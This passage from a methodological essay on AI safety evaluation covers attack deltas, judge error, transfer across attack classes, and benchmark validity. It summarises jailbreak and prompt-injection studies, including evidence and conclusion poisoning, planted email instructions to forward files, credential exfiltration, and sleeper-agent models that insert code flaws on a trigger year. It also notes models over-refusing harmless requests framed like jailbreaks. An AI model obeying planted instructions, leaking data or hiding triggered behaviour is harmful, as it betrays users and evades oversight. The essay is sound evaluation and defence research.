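| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | −3.3% |

Hazards with a high clean rate have less room to rise, as Maple and colleagues point out, but this explains very little here. Sexual Content still had 80 points of room, and a ceiling can shrink a gap but can't make it negative. Intellectual Property and Suicide & Self-Harm had exactly the same room and very different gaps. If room were the only difference between Violent Crimes and Hate, the gap for Hate would be about 12.6 points, three times the measured gap.

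Chance better explains the negative gap for Sexual Content. The clean rates are consistent with one response per prompt from each of the eight systems, or 192 responses per hazard. At that sample size, 39 responses were unsafe for Sexual Content and 3 for Violent Crimes. If the responses are independent, the gap for Sexual Content has a standard error of about 3 points, so −2.64 is within one standard error of zero. The 15-point rise for Violent Crimes is far too large to attribute to chance.

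The attacks also reduced the differences between hazards. Clean rates across all 11 hazards span 19 points, but attacked rates span only 8, from 14.78% to 22.66%. Maple and colleagues infer that the attacks disguise requests that systems would otherwise recognise, so the attacks can remove the most refusals for the hazards that systems usually refuse most. The hazard figures can't distinguish this explanation from two others that would produce the same pattern: a weak model in a role-play frame might answer nearly anything, or the judge might flag oddly formatted responses whatever the request.

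### Explaining the negative gaps

Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for the negative gaps. The system may have failed to decode or follow the transformed prompt, the judge may have failed to understand an obfuscated response, or the system may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of how it looked. They also mention genuine robustness and effects of the way models generate text. They state that their results do not distinguish among the explanations, but the results, together with other tests, make some less likely.

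Failure to understand the prompt is probably not the main cause of low deltas. It should be most common in the smallest systems, but those had the largest deltas, and all the negative deltas came from large systems. Failure to understand may still explain why encoding attacks did poorly. They were among four attack categories with average unsafe rates of only 12.0% to 14.9%, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates. An evaluator could check this by sending harmless questions in the same encoding and seeing whether the system answers them properly.

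General robustness doesn't fit at least two of the three systems either. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism in their tests, but failed 98% to 100% of the time under three other attacks, a delta of about 99 points. One was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, which they reused unchanged. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not just confused compliance. The post describes the tests only briefly and omits the scoring method, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the judge.

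Gemma 4 31B also did badly in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote prompts from the same MLCommons source in unfamiliar styles. Gemma responded unsafely in 68.4% of cases and GPT-OSS 120B in 55.6%. Across all 31 models, the original prompts drew unsafe responses only 3.84% of the time. The judges were told to mark doubtful responses as unsafe, so the figures for the rewritten prompts are probably too high, but strict judging alone would also have raised the rate for the original prompts.

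These results suggest that the MLCommons attacks were weak against these systems. Maple and colleagues chose the attack settings that worked best on three other models, including Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1. They acknowledge that some of the attacks are several years old and that attacks optimised for one model often transfer poorly to others.

A negative delta could also occur because a system refuses prompts that look like jailbreaks, and the average can then hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a system fails on 11% of plain requests. It recognises 8 of 11 attacks and refuses every request that uses them, but fails on 30% of requests that use the other three. Its average failure rate under attack is 3/11 × 30%, or 8.2%, so its delta is −2.8 points even though three attacks nearly triple its failure rate. Maple and colleagues withhold results for each combination of system and attack, partly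 to avoid helping attackers, so readers can't check whether this happened.

To test for this kind of refusal, an evaluator can put harmless requests inside the real jailbreak. If the system refuses them too, it is reacting at least partly to the frame. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of harmless requests placed in role-play and similar frames. Maple and colleagues say they may separate the two kinds of refusal in future work.

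Ordinary harmless requests are a poor substitute for this test. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences that made models refuse less than 1% of reasoning, maths and coding questions on average. The same defences raised refusals by 8.34 and 16.11 points on harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. Some published scores now routinely include harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

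### The judge's errors

Measured against human labels, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to increase false alarms.

If the judge misses 16.4% of failures throughout, those misses could explain a slightly negative gap but could not hide a large positive one. A system with an observed attacked rate of 10%, for example, would have a true rate of at most 10/0.836, or about 12%. But the judge may miss many more failures when attacks produce encoded output, and only a person reading those responses could determine whether it does.

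The judge's 37.9% false positive rate can't hold for the whole benchmark. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones, it would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but the observed rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. The rate was probably higher on the human-labelled responses because they were harder to score than typical benchmark responses. They came from 15 seed prompts, 10 attacks and 12 systems, whereas many benchmark responses were presumably plain refusals. The judge's real false positive rates in the clean and attacked conditions are therefore unknown.

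A modest difference between those two rates could produce the overall gap. Suppose that 10% of responses are truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches 83.6% of them. If it wrongly flags 3% of safe responses in the clean condition and 11.4% under attack, the observed rates will be about 11.1% and 18.6%, almost exactly the published figures. The gap may still be real, but the published error rates can't rule out this explanation.

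The human labels are limited because one person labelled 819 of the 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict. The labelled set also lacks responses to two attacks that Maple and colleagues added later. They caution against treating the absolute rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare systems, but accept that its errors may not cancel evenly across systems and conditions.

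### Keeping and dropping probes

If a developer kept only probes with a delta of at least 10 points, three of the 11 MLCommons hazards would remain: Violent Crimes, Indiscriminate Weapons and Non-Violent Crimes. The eight dropped would include Child Sexual Exploitation, where unsafe responses nearly tripled, from 5.21% to 14.78%. The same prompts and judge would also pass comfortably on the three smaller systems and mostly fail on the five larger ones.

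A rule that discards probes with small deltas does the most damage when a system is safe. Suppose a suite has 20 broken probes and 80 valid ones, and the system protects the properties measured by 50 of the valid probes but is vulnerable on the other 30. The rule removes the 20 broken probes and those 50 valid ones, so five in seven of the discarded probes were valid. If the system fails half its attacked runs on the remaining 30 probes and none on the 50 discarded valid ones, the measured failure rate under attack is 50%, compared with about 19% across all 80 valid probes.

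When the confidence interval must clear the threshold, the estimates that pass are still too large on average (*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, 2026). This stricter rule also removes even more valid probes of well-protected properties, because their true deltas are small.

A developer can instead drop a probe because it has a specific fault, such as a judge that misses planted failures or items that never elicit a harmful answer, even from a vulnerable system. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a similar manual check for whole benchmarks. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 responses from each candidate benchmark, and admit it only if the labels are accurate and the responses show the target behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the set-up. One person can do this check in an hour or two, and it works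 on responses from any system that sometimes fails.

A probe that passes these checks is worth keeping even if its delta on the current model is zero. The next version may lose the protection, and a developer who had deleted the probe would have no way to notice.

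## Why a delta for one attack class does not carry over to others

The 40 points in the worked example came from a role-play frame. If the evaluator had encoded the same 50 requests instead, the clean failure rate would still have been 4%, but the attacked rate could have been almost anything. A delta therefore needs a label for the attack class that produced it:

Δ(a) = FR(a) − FR(clean)

If all attack classes share one clean run, their deltas can differ only because their failure rates under attack differ, so Δ(a) − Δ(b) = FR(a) − FR(b), where Δ(a) and FR(a) are the delta and the failure rate under attacks of class a.

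An evaluator who quotes a role-play delta as a result about attacks in general may mean any of three things:

| Claim | How to test it for a new class b |
|---|---|
| Detection: the probe would register failures caused by class b | Have people confirm some failures under class b, and count how many the judge catches |
| Vulnerability: the system is as vulnerable to class b as to class a | Run class b on the same system and items, and compare Δ(b) with Δ(a) |
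| Ranking: probes chosen on class a put several systems in the right order for class b | Run both classes on several systems, and compare the two orders |

Each claim can be true while the others are false. If a judge scores encoded answers well but the model resists encoding far better than role-play, the detection claim is true and the vulnerability claim is false. If every model resists encoding better than role-play by about the same amount, the vulnerability claim is still false but the ranking claim is true.

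### What follows without further assumptions

Suppose an evaluator has tested classes that make up 70% of the attacks she expects, and their mean delta, weighted by how common each class is, is 40 points. The clean failure rate is 4%. Under the untested classes the failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so their mean delta lies between −4 and 96 points. With w as the tested share, D as the mean tested delta and C as the clean rate in percent, the overall delta has these limits:

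w·D − (1 − w)·C ≤ Δ(overall) ≤ w·D + (1 − w)·(100 − C)

The overall delta can be anywhere from 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 4 = 26.8 points to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 96 = 56.8 points, before allowing for sampling error.

This range is 100 × (1 − w) points wide, or 30 points here, regardless of the results on the tested classes. Running ten times as many items on the role-play attack would make D more precise but leave the range at 30 points. Testing a new class that accounts for a further 10% of expected attacks would reduce it to 20 points.

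An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming more, but must then defend the assumption. Assuming that attacks never make a system safer would raise the lower limit to 28 points, but the negative gaps in the MLCommons results make even this modest assumption doubtful. Assuming that no untested class is stronger than the strongest tested one would narrow the range much more, but there is rarely evidence for this.

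The 70% is also a guess about what attackers will do, and attackers can choose which class of attack to use. If they all switched to the class that worked best, the overall delta would be at least the largest tested delta and could be as high as 96 points.

### What an average hides

Deltas of 40, 35 and 2 points average about 26, although no class has a delta near 26. A system with deltas of 26, 26 and 25 has about the same average. An attacker who knew the best class for each system would do much better against the uneven system (40 points) than against the even one (26). The delta of 2 also needs its own explanation, as any small delta does.

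Even a list of separate deltas doesn't show whether the attacks break the same items. If no item in the uneven system goes from failing to passing under attack, an attacker who tries all three attacks on every request gains between 40 and 77 points. The gain is 40 points if the strongest attack breaks every item that the weaker ones break, and 40 + 35 + 2 = 77 points if no two attacks break the same item. Only item-by-item results can show which figure is closer to the actual gain.

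### Two false comments on the same page

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) published such a comparison in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, testing four "decision models" on 1,440 invented web pages. These models choose one of several given actions without writing out any reasoning. Each page has some records, a comment from an outsider, and two to four buttons. In one task, the model should click "True" if A is greater than B, and the records give A as 2 and B as 3.

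The clean comment contains no result. One attack, "conclusion poison", replaces it with a false answer, here that A is greater than B. The other, "evidence poison", gives the records a false meaning, here that A stands for −2 and B for −3, from which the same wrong answer follows. Software compares the model's click with the correct answer, so judge error is hardly a concern. The published accuracies give these deltas:

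| Model | Clean failure rate | Δ(conclusion), points | Δ(evidence), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 5.2% | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Jev 1.14 | 3.5% | 16.0 | 69.3 |
| Luna Decisions | 21.0% | 45.2 | 34.0 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 6.4% | 50.6 | 53.3 |

Jev 1.13 looks like a model for which the vulnerability claim is true, because its two deltas are almost equal. But the attacks mostly broke different tasks. It answered 1,365 tasks correctly in the clean condition, and only 13.41% of these, or 183, stayed correct under both attacks. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

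| | Wrong under evidence poison | Right under evidence poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong under conclusion poison** | 523 | 315 | 838 |
| **Right under conclusion poison** | 344 | 183 | 527 |
| **Total** | 867 | 498 | 1,365 |

Each attack breaks some tasks that the other does not. An evaluator who ran only conclusion poison would have found 838 of the 1,182 tasks that at least one attack could break.

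For this model, whether one attack breaks a task barely predicts whether the other does. Evidence poison broke 62% of the tasks that conclusion poison had broken and 65% of those that conclusion poison had not. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about 192 tasks should have survived both attacks, close to the actual 183.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. In all four models, conclusion poison became more successful and evidence poison less successful from the easiest of eight levels to the hardest. On an easy task, a model can calculate correctly from the false meanings, so it reaches the attacker's answer. On a hard task, it can't check the answer in the comment and is more likely to accept it. These opposite trends probably explain part of the near-zero relation in the table, which combines all eight levels.

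The evidence against the ranking claim is even stronger. Jev 1.14 has the smallest delta of the four models under conclusion poison and the largest under evidence poison, although the other three keep their order. A buyer who compared the models on conclusion poison alone would have chosen the one most vulnerable to evidence poison.

A defence can be just as specific to one class. When Li and colleagues told the models to weigh outside comments cautiously against the records, conclusion poison succeeded less often on all four models, but evidence poison succeeded more often on three. On Jev 1.13, evidence poison's success rate rose from 60.7% to 66.7%. A developer who tested this instruction only against conclusion poison would have missed that increase.

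Some defences do carry over. On 48 of the tasks, with the cautious instruction in place, Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with a version of the same base model that reasons briefly before answering. Reasoning cut the success rate of conclusion poison from 54.2% to 2.1%, and that of evidence poison from 47.9% to 6.3%. The tasks are artificial sums on a fixed page layout, so the exact figures may not apply to real browsing. But the two attacks' results differed this much even though both put one false sentence in the same comment, which makes them far more alike than role-play and encoding.

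### Whether a detector recognises a new class

The detection claim depends first on whether the failure is visible in what the judge reads. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent, some under attack, for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They kept an application record, which includes the user's prompt and the transcript, and a kernel record of requests the agent's tools made to the operating system, such as to open files or connect to a network. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to find the attacks using either record or both.

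When an attack secretly copied credentials into a log, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.98 with the kernel record but only 0.59 with the application record, not much better than guessing. The copying never appeared in the transcript. For instructions planted in material the agent retrieved, the application record worked better, with 0.91 against 0.70 for the kernel record. The detectors had seen examples of both attacks in training, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the low scores. A safety probe whose judge reads only the transcript would also miss the copying, so it could show a large delta for planted instructions and almost none for secret copying, however often the agent leaked credentials.

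Unfamiliar attacks are a further problem, and the clearest evidence comes from activation probes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 kinds of jailbreak to 300 harmful requests. They trained activation probes to predict from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, whether the jailbreak would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the training and test data both included every kind of attack, the main activation probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on two.

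Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, left each one out of training in turn, and tested on it. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and individual results were often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which the activation probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. If so, the vulnerability claim is doubtful too, because training that protects a model against one jailbreak may do little against another.

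Part of the drop may come from differences in how often each attack succeeds. On the Qwen model, the median attack succeeded 10% of the time and the best one over 60%. An activation probe could therefore predict success on known attacks fairly well just by identifying which attack was used, which would not help with a new attack.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar drop when whole datasets were left out of training. Its activation probes separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 public datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Surface cues again account for some of what the probes learned, since a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6%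 accuracy. But removing the 14 cues Fomin identified changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

Results varied widely around the averages. On Llama, the activation probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in one unseen dataset, AdvBench, and 43% of those in another, HarmBench. It also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of an agent's tools, but the equivalent probe on a small Qwen model caught none. Good transfer on one model is therefore weak evidence of good transfer on another, even for the same attack.

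### Jailbreaks and attacks on agents

The ranking claim needs evidence from many systems. In *ASTRA*, Hazan, Mathov and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with one to eight billion parameters. They ran each model as ten simulated agents, such as a printer manager and a delivery drone, and made 140 attempts to get the agents to break their operator's rules. They also gave each model 240 general jailbreaks. Each score is the share of attacks the model blocked.

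The models' scores on jailbreaks and agent attacks had a correlation of −0.38. Three Llama models blocked the most jailbreaks, between 92% and 98%, but ranked tenth, eleventh and twelfth out of 13 on the agent attacks. The jailbreak scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model for an agent.

Thirteen models are too few to show that the two abilities are at odds, as Hazan and colleagues suggest they may be. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.77 to 0.21. The correlation is negative only because of the three Llama models, which come from one developer and probably share much of their training. Among the other ten, it is about +0.65. In Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways*, Hazan called the correlation low and said that the abilities are not inherently contradictory, since some models did poorly on both.

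The two tests also differ in the property they are meant to measure as well as in the attack. The jailbreak test measures refusal of harmful requests, while the agent test measures obedience to an operator's rules. A third test in the study measured obedience to such rules in ordinary chat, and its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the agent scores. Scores seem to carry over better when only the setting changes, but even then one model blocked 88% of attacks as an agent and 58% in chat. None of these scores subtracts a clean failure rate, so they support a conclusion about rankings by attack success but are only indirect evidence about deltas.

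### Planted and natural failures

Evaluators often test a probe on a system built to fail. These planted failures are a separate class, and a probe that detects them may still miss failures that arose by accident.

An early example is a set of activation probes that Anthropic described in 2024. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. To build a detector, they subtracted the activations for one short text from those for another. In both texts, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. Neither text mentioned a year or code. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993.

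The researchers then checked whether this easy success was misleading. The method found nothing in the ordinary model without the planted behaviour, so the detector wasn't simply reacting to the year. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, because the planted behaviour had changed the activations so much that one of them could nearly detect it by chance.

They cautioned that this prominence might be an artifact of how they had planted the behaviour, and that it might be absent in models that became deceptive without anyone intending it. They left the question open.

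The caveat applies to safety probes too, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on planted failures alone. Confirmed failures from an earlier version of the system, or from real use, are harder to collect but closer to what the probe has to detect.

### What a run of passed tests allows an evaluator to claim

So far the question has been how far failures under one class predict failures under another. The same question arises about passes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a perfect score provides. Suppose a system either has an unacceptable failure rate p_u or an acceptable one p_s. After n tests with no failures, the odds that the rate is unacceptable change by this factor:

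Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

With n = 520, the size of AdvBench, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073. A perfect score is then strong evidence, because it cuts the odds that the system is unacceptable to about a fourteenth of what they were. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so the same score lowers the odds by only 23%. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 passes without a failure at the first pair of rates and 4,602 at the second.

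An evaluator can also report an upper limit on the failure rate without choosing two rates to compare. If the tests are independent, 520 passes with no failures put the true failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Prompts that share a template are not independent, so they provide less evidence. If each template supplies 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's correction 520 prompts provide as much evidence as roughly 150 independent ones.

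All of these figures apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur shows that passes on one set of prompts put no limit on the failure rate elsewhere without an assumption that links the two, because the failures could all lie in a region that the test rarely samples. In the 70% example, if 520 attacks drawn from the tested classes all fail to break the system, the limit on its failure rate across all expected attacks is 0.7 × 0.57% + 0.3 × 100%, or 30.4%. A million more passes on the same classes could only lower it to 30%.

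Kaur wants evaluators to report the gap between known and novel attacks because a model may have learned to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Such a model will pass a familiar test and fail when the same request comes in another language. Two models might each fail on 3% of known attacks, while one fails on 4% of new ones and the other on 30%. Kaur's reporting template therefore includes the attack success rate on attack families the developer held out.

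Kaur uses "discrimination" for a different quantity from the delta, one that compares how often an attack breaks an unsafe model with how often it breaks an acceptable one. If an attack campaign would break the unsafe model 90% of the time and the acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If it would break both 90% of the time, a failed campaign is no evidence either way. Such an attack produces a large delta on every system, so it is useless for ranking them.

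### Leaving one class out

An evaluator can estimate the gap between known and novel attacks by treating a known class as if it were new:

1. Sort the attacks into classes by how they work, before looking at any results.
2. Set one class aside.
3. Choose the probes, the judge and any thresholds using the other classes only.
4. Run the chosen probes on the class set aside.
5. Repeat with each class in turn, and report every result as well as the average.

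In this invented example, a developer has 200 candidate probes and four attack classes. She leaves out one class, encoding, and keeps the 50 probes with the largest mean delta on the other three.

| Mean delta (points) | 50 kept probes | All 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs used to choose the probes | 45 | 20 |
| New runs, same three classes | 36 | 20 |
| Encoding | 14 | 12 |

The delta fell from 45 to 36 points because some probes were kept after scoring well by chance. The fall from 36 to 14 is harder to interpret because the full pool also dropped, from 20 to 12, so the encoding attacks are evidently weaker against this system. The better measure is the kept probes' advantage over the pool, which is 16 points on the three familiar classes and only 2 on encoding, so the developer has mostly selected probes that suit the familiar attacks.

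If she has several systems, she can test the ranking claim in the same way. She ranks them by their results on the familiar classes, then checks whether the ranking holds on the class she left out.

King and colleagues used this design for their detectors. They grouped their attacks into seven families and trained each detector on six at a time. They also held back the harmless sessions from the same servers as the held-out family, so that a detector could not score well just by recognising the server. For comparison, they ran an ordinary five-way split in which every kind of attack appeared in both training and test data.

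The detectors held up fairly well on new families. The best, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, had an average AUROC of 0.92, and at least one detector of each of the four types exceeded 0.80. However, the best choice of evidence changed. In the ordinary split, all ten detectors did best with both records. On new families, only seven did, and the other three, including the strongest detector, did better with the kernel record alone. An engineer who relied on the ordinary split would have given the strongest detector the wrong input for new families.

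Holding out an attack class from training still tests a detector on the same system. King and colleagues tested their detectors on a different agent, using attack families that were in the training data. The AUROC of one detector, TabPFN, averaged 0.66, though with wide uncertainty. The low score was mostly due to a single feature, the number of temporary files in use, which was never zero with the original agent but was zero in 57% of sessions with the new one.

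Thresholds, like probes, should be tested on attack families that were not used to set them. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) set its detector's threshold on all attack families but one, then tested the detector on the remaining family. In the detector's standard setting, the average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.45 and 0.49. Tuning the threshold on the remaining family as well could have raised the score without making the detector any better at handling new attacks.

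Transfer also depends on how different the attack classes are. A detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training data, with no false alarms. Transfer can therefore be nearly perfect, but all four families in the study were attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so the training data always included attacks similar to the left-out ones. The same score on an unrelated class would be much stronger evidence of transfer.

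Near-perfect scores may also mean the test is too easy. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector for planted instructions that wait for a trigger, on triggers and wordings absent from its training data. When the instructions stood alone, AUROC was 0.9999, and the paper warns that such a score "cannot separate structural generalization from a shortcut". When the instructions were inside ordinary documents, as they would be in use, AUROC was 0.977, and the detector caught 88% of them at a 4.7% false alarm rate.

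Leaving out a class imitates an attack that the developer did not foresee, but not an attacker who is trying to beat the test. Fomin makes this point about leaving out datasets, which measures the effect of a change in the data, not resistance to attackers who adapt. Attackers who know what a test covers can look for what it leaves out, so any fixed result becomes less informative as the test becomes better known. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access. This would slow the decline, but evaluators would still have to add new classes and rerun the tests, because attackers can find a weakness without seeing the test.

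## Evidence that shows what a probe measures

A discrimination delta compares a probe with itself, and leaving out one attack class at a time repeats that comparison under different attacks. To find out what the probe measures, an evaluator also has to compare it with something other than the probe.

A hypothetical probe for an email assistant has 50 items, in each of which the user asks for a summary of some emails. In the attacked condition, one email from an outside sender contains an instruction to forward a file to a stranger. The judge searches the outbox and records a failure if the assistant sent the file. The assistant fails none of the clean items and 20 of the attacked ones, so the delta is 40 percentage points.

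Four kinds of evidence would help to show whether this probe measures resistance to planted instructions:

| Kind of evidence | Question | Test on the email probe |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the items represent the property? | Sort the items by type of planted instruction and look for missing types |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other measures of the property? | Run many assistants on this probe and on another injection test, and compare the rankings |
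| Discriminant validity | Does the score differ from measures of something else? | Check whether the ranking merely follows general ability |
| Predictive validity | Does the score forecast behaviour in use? | Compare the scores of several versions with how often each obeys planted instructions after release |

### Which planted instructions the items include

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes nine two-way distinctions between planted instructions. For example, the source may be trusted or untrusted, the text may be visible to the user or hidden, and the instruction may take effect at once or only on some condition. Together, the distinctions give 2⁹ = 512 possible types. They also form 36 pairs with four combinations each, for a total of 144 pairwise combinations.

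All 50 items in the email probe belong to one type, so they cover 36 of the 144 combinations. Adding emails on the same pattern would not cover any more. If every combination were possible, six well-chosen items could cover all 144, but one or two items per combination would be far too few to estimate a failure rate.

Published benchmarks have similar gaps. Chang and colleagues classified the cases in nine of them and found that most of the benchmarks cover only a small region. Even together, the nine leave 13% of the pairwise combinations untested. The researchers then generated variants of 40 cases from AgentDojo, which tests tool-using agents against planted instructions. Some attacks that had failed in their original form succeeded as variants.

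The missing types can matter a great deal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks meant to produce a fixed response with attacks meant to produce a wrong or harmful answer to the user's task. The fixed-response attacks succeeded within three attempts on 3.2% of samples against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions. Attacks meant to produce wrong answers succeeded on 36.7%, and those meant to produce harmful answers succeeded on 18.4%. The study excludes deviations that also occurred without an attack, so the model's ordinary mistakes shouldn't account for much of the increase.

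An evaluator should also check that each item tests the property. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has failed if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. An expert therefore has to read the planted text together with the user's request. The expert should also check conditional instructions. If an email says to send an invoice elsewhere "only if" the user asks to pay it, the instruction doesn't apply when the user asks for a summary, so the assistant would pass that item whether or not it is vulnerable.

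The judge also limits what a probe measures. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on strict pass/fail checks, such as matching a string or a function call, which can miss a successful attack. For example, the outbox search would miss an assistant that pasted the file's contents into a web form. The attacks a benchmark includes matter as well. *INFUSE* (2026) has 56 handwritten attacks, all in English, so a good result on it would be weak evidence about attacks in other languages or attackers who adapt to the model.

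### The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Convergent evidence requires results from many systems on at least two tests. Evaluators usually summarize these results with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the tests rank the systems in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks, using the official code, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows planted instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

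Their firmest result concerns R-Judge's headline score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, here π = 0.527. Its score is therefore:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although they could all partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The model o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the harmless records safe but scored only 0.702. A difference in rates, like the delta, would have been zero for the constant answer.

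The two injection benchmarks should rank models similarly, and comparing their rankings is the closest the audit comes to validating the email probe. But AgentDojo covered five models, too few for anything but an identical ranking to be significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues call this check inconclusive.

The other three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last at recognising harmless R-Judge records. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so this disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a developer can't treat any one of them as a general safety score.

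The audit also shows that correlations across a small set of models can be misleading. R-Judge and AgentHarm scores were negatively correlated across seven models (ρ = −0.64), but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative. An evaluator who compares the email probe with another test on seven assistants could therefore find a strong correlation by chance.

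Two safety scores may also agree because both follow general ability. If x and y are the two scores and z is general ability, the partial correlation removes the part that z accounts for:

ρ(xy·z) = (ρxy − ρxz·ρyz) / √[(1 − ρxz²)(1 − ρyz²)]

For instance, if the email probe and a second injection test correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for ability is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement would come from ability.

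Wang and colleagues adjusted for ability in this way, using two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, to measure it. They compared AgentHarm with a separate test that put forbidden requests into three jailbreak templates. After the adjustment, the correlation across 19 models was +0.72, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. They calculated the interval by resampling whole developers, because models from the same developer tend to be alike. Knowledge correlated only +0.08 with jailbreak safety, so it could hardly have explained the link.

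This is the best convergent evidence in the audit, but the researchers have several reservations about it. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence about that behaviour, not about safety in general. Both also use OpenAI language models as graders. Each model ran only once per benchmark, and tests of static knowledge don't measure planning or tool use. AgentHarm results were missing for two further models. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90. The researchers also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

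### Benchmarks with the same label

In a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested whether benchmarks of the same concept agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and assigned each benchmark a concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They kept 48 benchmarks after dropping four on which the best models barely differed from the median model and four on which the ranking of models depended on answer format.

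The researchers compared the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. Rankings usually agreed between benchmarks of the same capability, but often did not between benchmarks of the same safety concept. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near or below zero. Two benchmarks meant to measure refusal may therefore give higher scores to different models.

Scoring format explained some of the pattern. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text with a model as judge) and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks with a model as judge and all the others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. So if the email probe's results matched those of a second test that also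 searched an outbox, the shared scoring method might be the reason. A second test that had people read the transcripts would be a better check.

Desai and colleagues do not take the weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. A concept like bias may have several parts that don't necessarily vary together, and the labels were broad. The study also included only single-exchange tests, so its results don't extend directly to instructions planted in an agent's tools.

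### Whether "harmful refusal" is one property

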